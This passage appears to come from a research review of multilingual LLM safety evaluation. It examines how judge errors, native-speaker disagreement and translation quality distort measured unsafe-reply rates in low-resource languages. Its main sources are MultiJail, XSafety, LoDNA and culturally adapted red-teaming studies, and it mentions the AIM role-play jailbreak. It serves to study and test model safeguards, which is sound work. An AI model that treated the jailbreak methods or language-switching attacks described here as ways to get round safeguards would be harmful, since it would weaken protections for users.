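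The Thai and Bengali checks are more useful, but 30 replies are enough to reveal only a very bad judge. The overall figures also don't show whether GPT-5.2 mostly missed unsafe replies or flagged safe ones. At 93.2% agreement, a rater and GPT-5.2 disagreed on about 20 of the 300 replies. Suppose 45 replies were truly unsafe. If all 20 disagreements were missed unsafe replies, GPT-5.2's sensitivity would be 56%. If all were false alarms, its specificity would be 92%. In English, the mean kappa between the raters and GPT-5.2 was 0.96, higher than for the ten languages together. This may be because GPT-5.2 was more accurate in English, or because the raters were.

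The researchers also read 300 prompts and replies from models that had looked less safe in English than in low-resource languages. They confirmed that the English replies complied in detail, while the replies in low-resource languages were brief refusals. Machine translation probably distorts short refusals less than most replies, so this check is more convincing than its reliance on translation might suggest.

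In the joint government test described by Vij and colleagues, the judge and the human annotators disagreed in Telugu and Japanese by at least as much as the human-labelled results differed between languages. The judge's errors could therefore hide or create a difference as large as the one the test was meant to measure, unless most of them cancelled out.

Two studies found more reassuring results, but on tasks other than judging safety. *M-GATE* (2026) found no drop in agreement between judges and people in low-resource languages, but it covered grammar and translation. In Yoon and colleagues' study, native speakers agreed with the judge about equally in English, Korean and Chinese, but they were comparing how helpful replies were, and none of the three is a low-resource language.

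### When native speakers disagree

Native speakers also make mistakes, and some replies have no clearly correct label. In *TukaBench*, all three speakers chose different labels for 85 of the 1,500 replies (5.7%), including 36 in Amharic. The Amharic speakers split three ways on 14.4% of replies, compared with about 12% if they had labelled at random in the proportions of the published Amharic results.

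This comparison is rough, because each speaker's proportions may have differed from those of the group. One speaker who understood "deflected" differently from the other two could also have caused many of the splits. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-4.1's low agreement in Amharic may be partly due to unreliable human labels, not just the script. The published Amharic rates may be affected too. They add up to 100% of the replies, so they must include the three-way splits under one of the labels. Up to 14 points of the 63.2% for "deflected" could come from these splits.

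Igbo is a better test of the judge, GPT-4.1, because the Igbo speakers evidently shared an understanding of the labels. They split three ways on only 1.6% of replies, while random labelling would have produced such splits about 18% of the time. GPT-4.1 still disagreed with the majority on 42% of replies.

The number of labels probably affects how well people agree. The GlobalLies annotators chose only between "complied" and "refused", and a finished article is easy to tell from a refusal. Deciding whether a vague answer is unsafe or merely useless is harder. Mondal and colleagues had two speakers score every reply but report only how well the speakers agreed with Gemini, not with each other, so readers can't tell whether Gemini's kappa of 0.81 in Marathi is lower than the kappa between the two speakers.

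According to the review of multilingual studies, Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to rate text quality higher than people did when the human raters disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. If the same tendency applied to safety, a judge would be too lenient on borderline replies, and more so in the languages where such replies are most common. Leaving disputed replies out of the validation, as Akinode and colleagues did with the three-way splits, makes the judge look better than it is on the full set.

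Human errors distort a judge's estimated sensitivity most when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe and a speaker labels 95% of the unsafe replies and 95% of the safe ones correctly. The speaker will mark about 48 unsafe replies and about 48 safe ones as unsafe. A perfect judge would flag only the 50 unsafe replies, so it would appear to miss half of those the speaker marked, and its estimated sensitivity would be 50%. A researcher who used that figure to correct the measured rate of unsafe replies would roughly double it.

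With three such speakers and a majority vote, only about 7 safe replies would get the wrong label, and the perfect judge's estimated sensitivity would rise to 88%. This assumes the speakers make their mistakes independently, which they probably won't when a reply is ambiguous or in a dialect none of them speaks.

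## How much of the gap remains when the errors are separated

Native speakers' labels can correct for a judge's errors, but few studies have enough of these labels. Some researchers have instead changed one step of the measurement and kept the rest the same. Others have used a statistical model to separate the causes of an unsafe reply.

### The same prompts translated twice

Deng and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023 using MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts. They sent the prompts to the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in English and in nine other languages, using translations by native speakers. GPT-4 labelled the replies after they were translated back into English, so it graded its own replies as well as ChatGPT's.

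| Languages | ChatGPT, unsafe | ChatGPT, invalid | GPT-4, unsafe | GPT-4, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

The resource gap was 10.6 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for GPT-4. Counting invalid replies as unsafe would widen the gaps to 16.7 and 12.5 points, because most of the invalid replies were in Javanese and Bengali. ChatGPT's unsafe rates were only weakly related to resource level. Its Swahili rate of 7.9% was the same as its Vietnamese rate and less than half its Thai rate of 18.1%. GPT-4 had higher unsafe rates in all three low-resource languages than in any of the other languages.

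The researchers then replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations and tested ChatGPT again. The average unsafe rate over the nine languages rose from 10.2% to 11.2%, a difference of about 27 replies in 2,835. In a separate test, making ChatGPT's word choice slightly more random raised the average by 1.25 points, so a change of one point could easily have causes other than translation.

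This comparison shows that ChatGPT's high average rate does not depend on whether a person or a program translated the prompts. It doesn't show that either set of translations was faithful, since both can mistranslate the same slang. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. If the whole increase came from the three low-resource languages, their rate would have risen by 2.9 points, which is more than a quarter of ChatGPT's gap. The comparison can't detect errors in back-translation or judging, because those steps stayed the same.

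Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough limit on how often GPT-4, the judge, missed unsafe replies. Deng and colleagues added AIM, the English role-play prompt, to each translated request. ChatGPT's measured unsafe rate was then 81.9% in the high-resource languages and 79.4% in the low-resource ones. A measured rate is a weighted average of the judge's sensitivity and its false alarm rate, so it can't be higher than both. Unless GPT-4 flagged safe replies at a higher rate than unsafe ones, it caught at least 79% of the unsafe replies in the low-resource languages. However, replies to AIM were probably more blatant than those in the main test, and some may have been in English, so GPT-4 may have missed a larger share of unsafe replies in the main test.

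### A statistical model of 1.9 million replies

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reused the MultiJail prompts to test 16 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. From each configuration they collected ten replies to each prompt in each language, about 1.9 million replies in total. They chose ten after a simulation in which ten replies per prompt recovered 73% of the variation along the main underlying pattern and single replies recovered 24%.

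They analysed the labels with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A student's score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the theory estimates the two separately. Here the language models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0 and 88% for 2.

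| Symbol | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder prompts are to refuse in this language |
| τ | Prompt and language | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |
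| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are 0 there. Suppose a model has a θ of 1, and the sandwich prompt has a β of −1 and an α of 1. The sum is 2, so the model gives a safe reply in English 88% of the time. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the sum drops to 1.2 and the probability of a safe reply drops to 77%. If the Swahili prompt also has a prompt-specific gap τ of 1.5, the sum is −0.3 and the probability is 43%.

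The labels alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 would leave all the predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchor prompts, whose difficulty relative to the others is about the same in every language. They first removed prompts that nearly always or nearly never got a safe reply. For the rest, they calculated a standard statistic for how differently a prompt behaves in English and in another language, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. They held τ very close to 0 for these 40. For the other 275, they used a method that shrinks small values of τ towards 0 but leaves large ones mostly intact.

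They tested this procedure on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had gaps. With gaps like those in the real data, 2.5% of the chosen anchors were wrong when a tenth of the prompts had a gap, and 27% were wrong when half did. When half of the prompts had gaps that all pointed in the same direction, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse than choosing them at random.

Translation and judging errors could well affect many prompts in the same direction, and the formula has no separate term for either. If translation made every Swahili prompt slightly less threatening, the effect would appear as part of γ, the difficulty of Swahili. If the judge often scored Swahili replies wrongly, that would raise or lower γ, or δ if the errors were more common for some models than others. The item response model can identify individual prompts with unusual results in a language, but when a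 whole language looks less safe, it can't separate the effects of the models, the translations and the judge.

### What translation quality explained

Large prompt-specific gaps were most common in two low-resource languages, Javanese and Swahili. The gap was larger than the language's overall shift in difficulty for 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Language and type of harm together explained only about 8% of the variation in the gaps, so most of it was specific to individual prompts.

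The gaps are not just random noise. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half and estimated the gaps in each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90. Including τ also improved predictions of replies left out of the analysis. But a mistranslated prompt affects both halves, so translation errors can still produce stable gaps.

Translation quality explained about 1% of the variance in the prompt-specific gap. This figure comes from a rank correlation of about −0.10 between the automatic quality scores and the gaps, calculated within each language. The audit found that severe mistranslations were over-represented among the 50 largest gaps, which is compatible with this figure because a rank correlation gives little extra weight to a few extreme values.

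The native speakers' ratings show the same pattern. In Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the average gap was 0.58 for the 40 poor or unintelligible translations and 0.13 for the good ones. But six of the 40 account for nearly 90% of their total gap. The other 34 average about 0.08, although the 0.13 for good translations still includes outliers. Most poor translations therefore seem to have had little effect on the labels, and a few seem to have had a very large effect.

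Noise in automatic quality scores weakens their correlation with other measures. In Bengali, the scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the native speaker's ratings. If this were typical, a true correlation of −0.35 between translation quality and the gap would be measured as −0.10, and quality would explain about 12% of the variance instead of 1%. But the native speakers' ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps either (−0.01), so noise in the automatic scores is probably not masking a strong relationship in these three languages.

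The 1% figure is less certain for Swahili and Javanese, because no native speaker rated those translations. It also covers only differences between prompts within a language, so translation could explain more than 1% of the resource gap. If every Javanese translation were equally clumsy, quality would not vary within Javanese and could not correlate with anything. Even if the clumsiness had doubled the unsafe response rate, that effect would be part of γ.

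The "hot-wire" prompt had one of the largest gaps in each of seven languages, from 5.0 in Italian to 8.6 in Swahili, so one bad translation can't be the cause. The prompt may have been mistranslated repeatedly, or its English wording may be unusually easy to refuse. "Hot-wire" strongly suggests car theft, while a faithful translation may describe starting a car in words that also have innocent uses. Because the gaps are measured against English, this difference would make the prompt look unusually difficult in every other language.

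Some of the outliers depend on this choice of reference language. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. On average, two such analyses shared about 55 of their 100 largest gaps. That is far more than chance would produce, but nearly half of each list of 100 changed with the reference language.

### Models that are least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe response rate was higher in English than in any other language. This was true of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The GPT models mostly showed the expected pattern, often with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. The count stayed between 19 and 22 when the reference language was changed.

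Averaged over all the Grok configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was largest for the versions that answer without a reasoning step, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For the versions that reason first, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. English also had the highest rate across all 61 configurations, but this partly reflects the choice of models, since Grok made up a quarter of the configurations and had the highest rates.

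Requests lost in translation are unlikely to explain Grok's reversal. Suppose the non-reasoning versions were as unsafe in Bengali as in English, and every prompt that lost its request got a safe reply. Translation would then have had to remove the request from 47% of the Bengali prompts to lower the measured rate of unsafe replies from 35.4% to 18.8%. The native speakers found notable or serious faults in only 11% of the translations they rated.

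Zhang and colleagues also argue that translation problems can't explain why Grok and GPT differ, because all the models received the same prompts. This argument is weakened by the fact that the same mistranslation can raise one model's measured unsafe rate and lower another's. Suppose 11% of prompts lose their request in translation and 15% of the replies to those prompts are labelled unsafe. The measured rate would then be 2.2 percentage points too low for a model with a true rate of 35%, and 1.1 points too high for one with a true rate of 5%. Effects of this size are much too small to produce the reversal.

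The researchers repeated the analysis on part of XSafety, a benchmark of about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, which Wang and colleagues had translated with Google Translate. They used 3,080 prompts and took one reply to each. Six of the ten languages were not in the original analysis. Errors in accessing the models ruined the data for eight Gemini configurations, which left 53 configurations in total.

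English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, but not the same 22, with the reversal appearing in eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal therefore occurs across more than one set of prompts and more than one company's models, but whether a particular model shows it can depend on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the reversal is not a translation artefact, because the two benchmarks used different translation methods. However, machine translation may lose more of the original requests, which can make a model look safer outside English. A reversal on XSafety is therefore less convincing than one on MultiJail.

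Translation quality had an even weaker correlation with the prompt-specific gap on XSafety, at about −0.02. This adds little to the MultiJail result because the XSafety gaps were estimated from only one reply per prompt, and the much greater random noise would hide a modest relationship.

A judge that misses unsafe replies in low-resource languages could also produce a reversal. If Grok were equally unsafe in every language and GPT-5.2 labelled all the English replies correctly, GPT-5.2 would have had to miss 44% of the unsafe replies in Bengali, 33% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Such error rates are possible, since the native speakers' labels in *TukaBench* suggest that GPT-4.1 missed at least 44% of unsafe replies in six African languages. The different results for the GPT models don't rule this out, because a judge that misses a third of unsafe replies can still detect a large enough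 gap.

The best evidence against this explanation is the researchers' manual check of 300 prompts and replies, in which they found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in low-resource languages. If GPT-5.2 had missed enough unsafe replies to create the reversal, about 8 to 11% of the replies it labelled safe in the three low-resource languages would have been unsafe. A random sample of 100 of those replies should have contained about nine unsafe ones.

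The check is limited because the researchers were checking their own result, and they do not report how many of the 300 replies were in each language or whether they found any errors. They do not mention any Swahili or Javanese speakers taking part, so they may have relied on machine translation again. However, machine translation would rarely turn detailed instructions into short refusals. The reversal in Grok is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

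### Why a correction can remove too much

Comparisons within a language miss errors that affect the whole language. To account for these, researchers could measure translation quality in each language and subtract the part of the difference in unsafe response rates that it predicts. But this can remove real safety failures along with the translation errors, because the tested model is also weakest in the languages that translate badly.

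In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 14 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, translate English texts into other languages. They then compared the quality of each model's translations with its results on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the median correlation between test results and translation quality was 0.87 to 0.91 across three quality scores trained on human ratings. On a reading test in 115 languages, one of these scores correlated at 0.94 with Phi-4's accuracy.

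Suppose translation errors have no effect on safety, and unsafe response rates depend only on how well the model knows the language. If the correlation between translation quality and the model's knowledge of a language is 0.9, translation quality would still predict 81% of the variation in rates between languages (0.9² = 0.81). A researcher who subtracted that part would wrongly conclude that translation errors caused most of the variation.

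Including both translation quality and language knowledge in the analysis helps only if there are enough languages. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error for each effect is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. MultiJail has only ten languages, so an analysis of its average rates probably could not separate the two effects.

The real correlation may be lower, because Issaka and colleagues measured translations by the tested models, whereas safety studies usually use a separate translator. Both learn from existing text, so they should make errors in many of the same languages, but a specialised translator may handle a language that a small chat model can barely translate.

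Some of the tests also contained machine-translated questions. If these questions were faulty in the same languages that the models translated badly, they would have lowered accuracy further in those languages and inflated the correlation. The correlation was 0.97 on HellaSwag, one of these tests, but the median was only 0.62 on INCLUDE, which tests knowledge in the settings where people use each language. Some of the other results come from as few as three languages, and none of the tests measured safety. But even a correlation of 0.62 would let translation quality predict 38% of the variation in my example's unsafe rates without causing any of it.

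Corrections for judging errors have the same problem if they use a general measure of the judge's ability in a language, because the judge and the tested model are probably strongest in the same languages. Comparing the judge's verdicts with native speakers' labels avoids this problem by measuring the judge's errors directly. Similarly, the effect of translation errors can be measured by repairing or replacing the prompts and retesting the same model in the same language.

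### Prompts adapted to local culture

Oppong and colleagues varied only the prompts, using LoDNA, their set of literal and localized versions of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Both versions shared little of the English pattern of differences between harmful and safe prompts in the models' internal activations. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili, where the share was 27.3% for the literal prompts and 27.7% for the localized ones. In the two other models tested, the Swahili share was negative, meaning that harmful and safe prompts differed in the opposite direction from English.

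The researchers also measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the test language. This measurement needs neither a judge nor back-translation. The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones, so localizing the prompts made almost no difference.

Oppong and colleagues interpret these low probabilities as a failure to refuse in over 98.8% of cases, but models can refuse in many other ways. In one of the paper's examples, Llama replies in Swahili that it is unable to open bank accounts. Native speakers accepted this as a safe response, although it doesn't begin with an apology. The paper also gives no comparable probability for English, so the 1% can't be used to measure a gap between languages.

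The two measures also conflict. Hausa prompts had a 3.6% chance of a standard refusal, compared with about 0.2% for each of the other three languages, yet activations on Hausa prompts showed almost none of the English pattern. If that pattern predicted refusals well, Swahili in Llama should have had the higher chance of refusal instead, but the Swahili average across the models was only 0.2%.

The low shares may partly come from the choice of safe prompts. The researchers compared harmful prompts with safe ones in each language, but took the safe ones from different datasets. The Twi examples came from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other African languages from a set of instructions and answers. Differences in topic and style between these datasets could make the directions look less alike even if a model recognised harm equally well in every language. English is also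 the only well-resourced language in the study. Including another would show how much of the pattern normally carries over.

Native speakers who read the replies found repeated phrases, copied prompts and switches into other languages, especially in Twi and Amharic. Many of these replies would count as unclear in an ordinary safety test. The paper is inconsistent about one Swahili reply, in which Mistral agrees to find a buyer for stolen goods. The main text uses the reply to show that the model understood the request, but the note under the example says the model's understanding was limited. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result comes from weak safeguards and how much from poor command of the language.

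LoDNA is a mild test of cultural adaptation because some of its localized prompts barely differ from the literal ones. In one Swahili pair, the only change is a more colloquial word for "fake". *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) uses larger changes, with 500 pairs of harmful prompts in each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. For one version in each pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the English original directly. For the other, it used templates that kept the harmful intent but left blanks for details such as the target and the place. The blanks were filled with material that experts had collected from local news, laws and online discussions, and the experts reviewed the finished prompts.

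GPT-4.1 judged the replies of four open models. The table shows the average unsafe response rates.

| Language | Direct translation | Adapted prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 points |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 points |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 points |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 points |

The adapted prompts raised the rate for every model in every language. But because the increases were similar, the gap between Khmer, a low-resource language, and Korean only narrowed from 22.5 to 21.9 points. In this study, direct translation made the models look safer in all four languages but had little effect on the difference between languages.

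The choice of model mattered far more. The next table shows how many points higher the unsafe response rate was in Khmer than in Korean.

| Model | Direct translation | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −4.0 | −0.2 |

Adapting the prompts changed the gap by at most 8 points, while switching models changed it by up to 47. Gemma was about as safe in Khmer as in Korean. EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, had the largest gap with direct translation.

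Choi and colleagues attribute the higher rates for adapted prompts to culture, but the templates may also have made the requests more specific. GPT-4.1 rated the adapted prompts as more plausible and a better fit for their category of harm, as well as more culturally detailed. Rewriting the English prompts with the same templates and American details would show how much of the increase comes from the rewriting. Without that comparison, a 9-point increase isn't a reliable measure of how much translation lowers the measured risk.

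The researchers do not report any human check of GPT-4.1's safety labels, so some of the gap could come from safe Khmer replies wrongly labelled unsafe. Gemma's results suggest a limit on this error. GPT-4.1 labelled only 15.6% of Gemma's replies to the directly translated Khmer prompts as unsafe, so it mislabelled at most 15.6% of the safe ones, unless it flagged safe replies more often than unsafe ones. If the same limit applied to Qwen, whose measured rate was 62.7%, at least 56% of its Khmer replies would truly be unsafe. Qwen's measured rate in Korean was 22.2%, so most of its gap would remain if the Korean labels were accurate. However, the limit may not apply to Qwen, because Qwen may write more muddled Khmer than Gemma, and GPT-4.1 may be more likely to label muddled replies unsafe.
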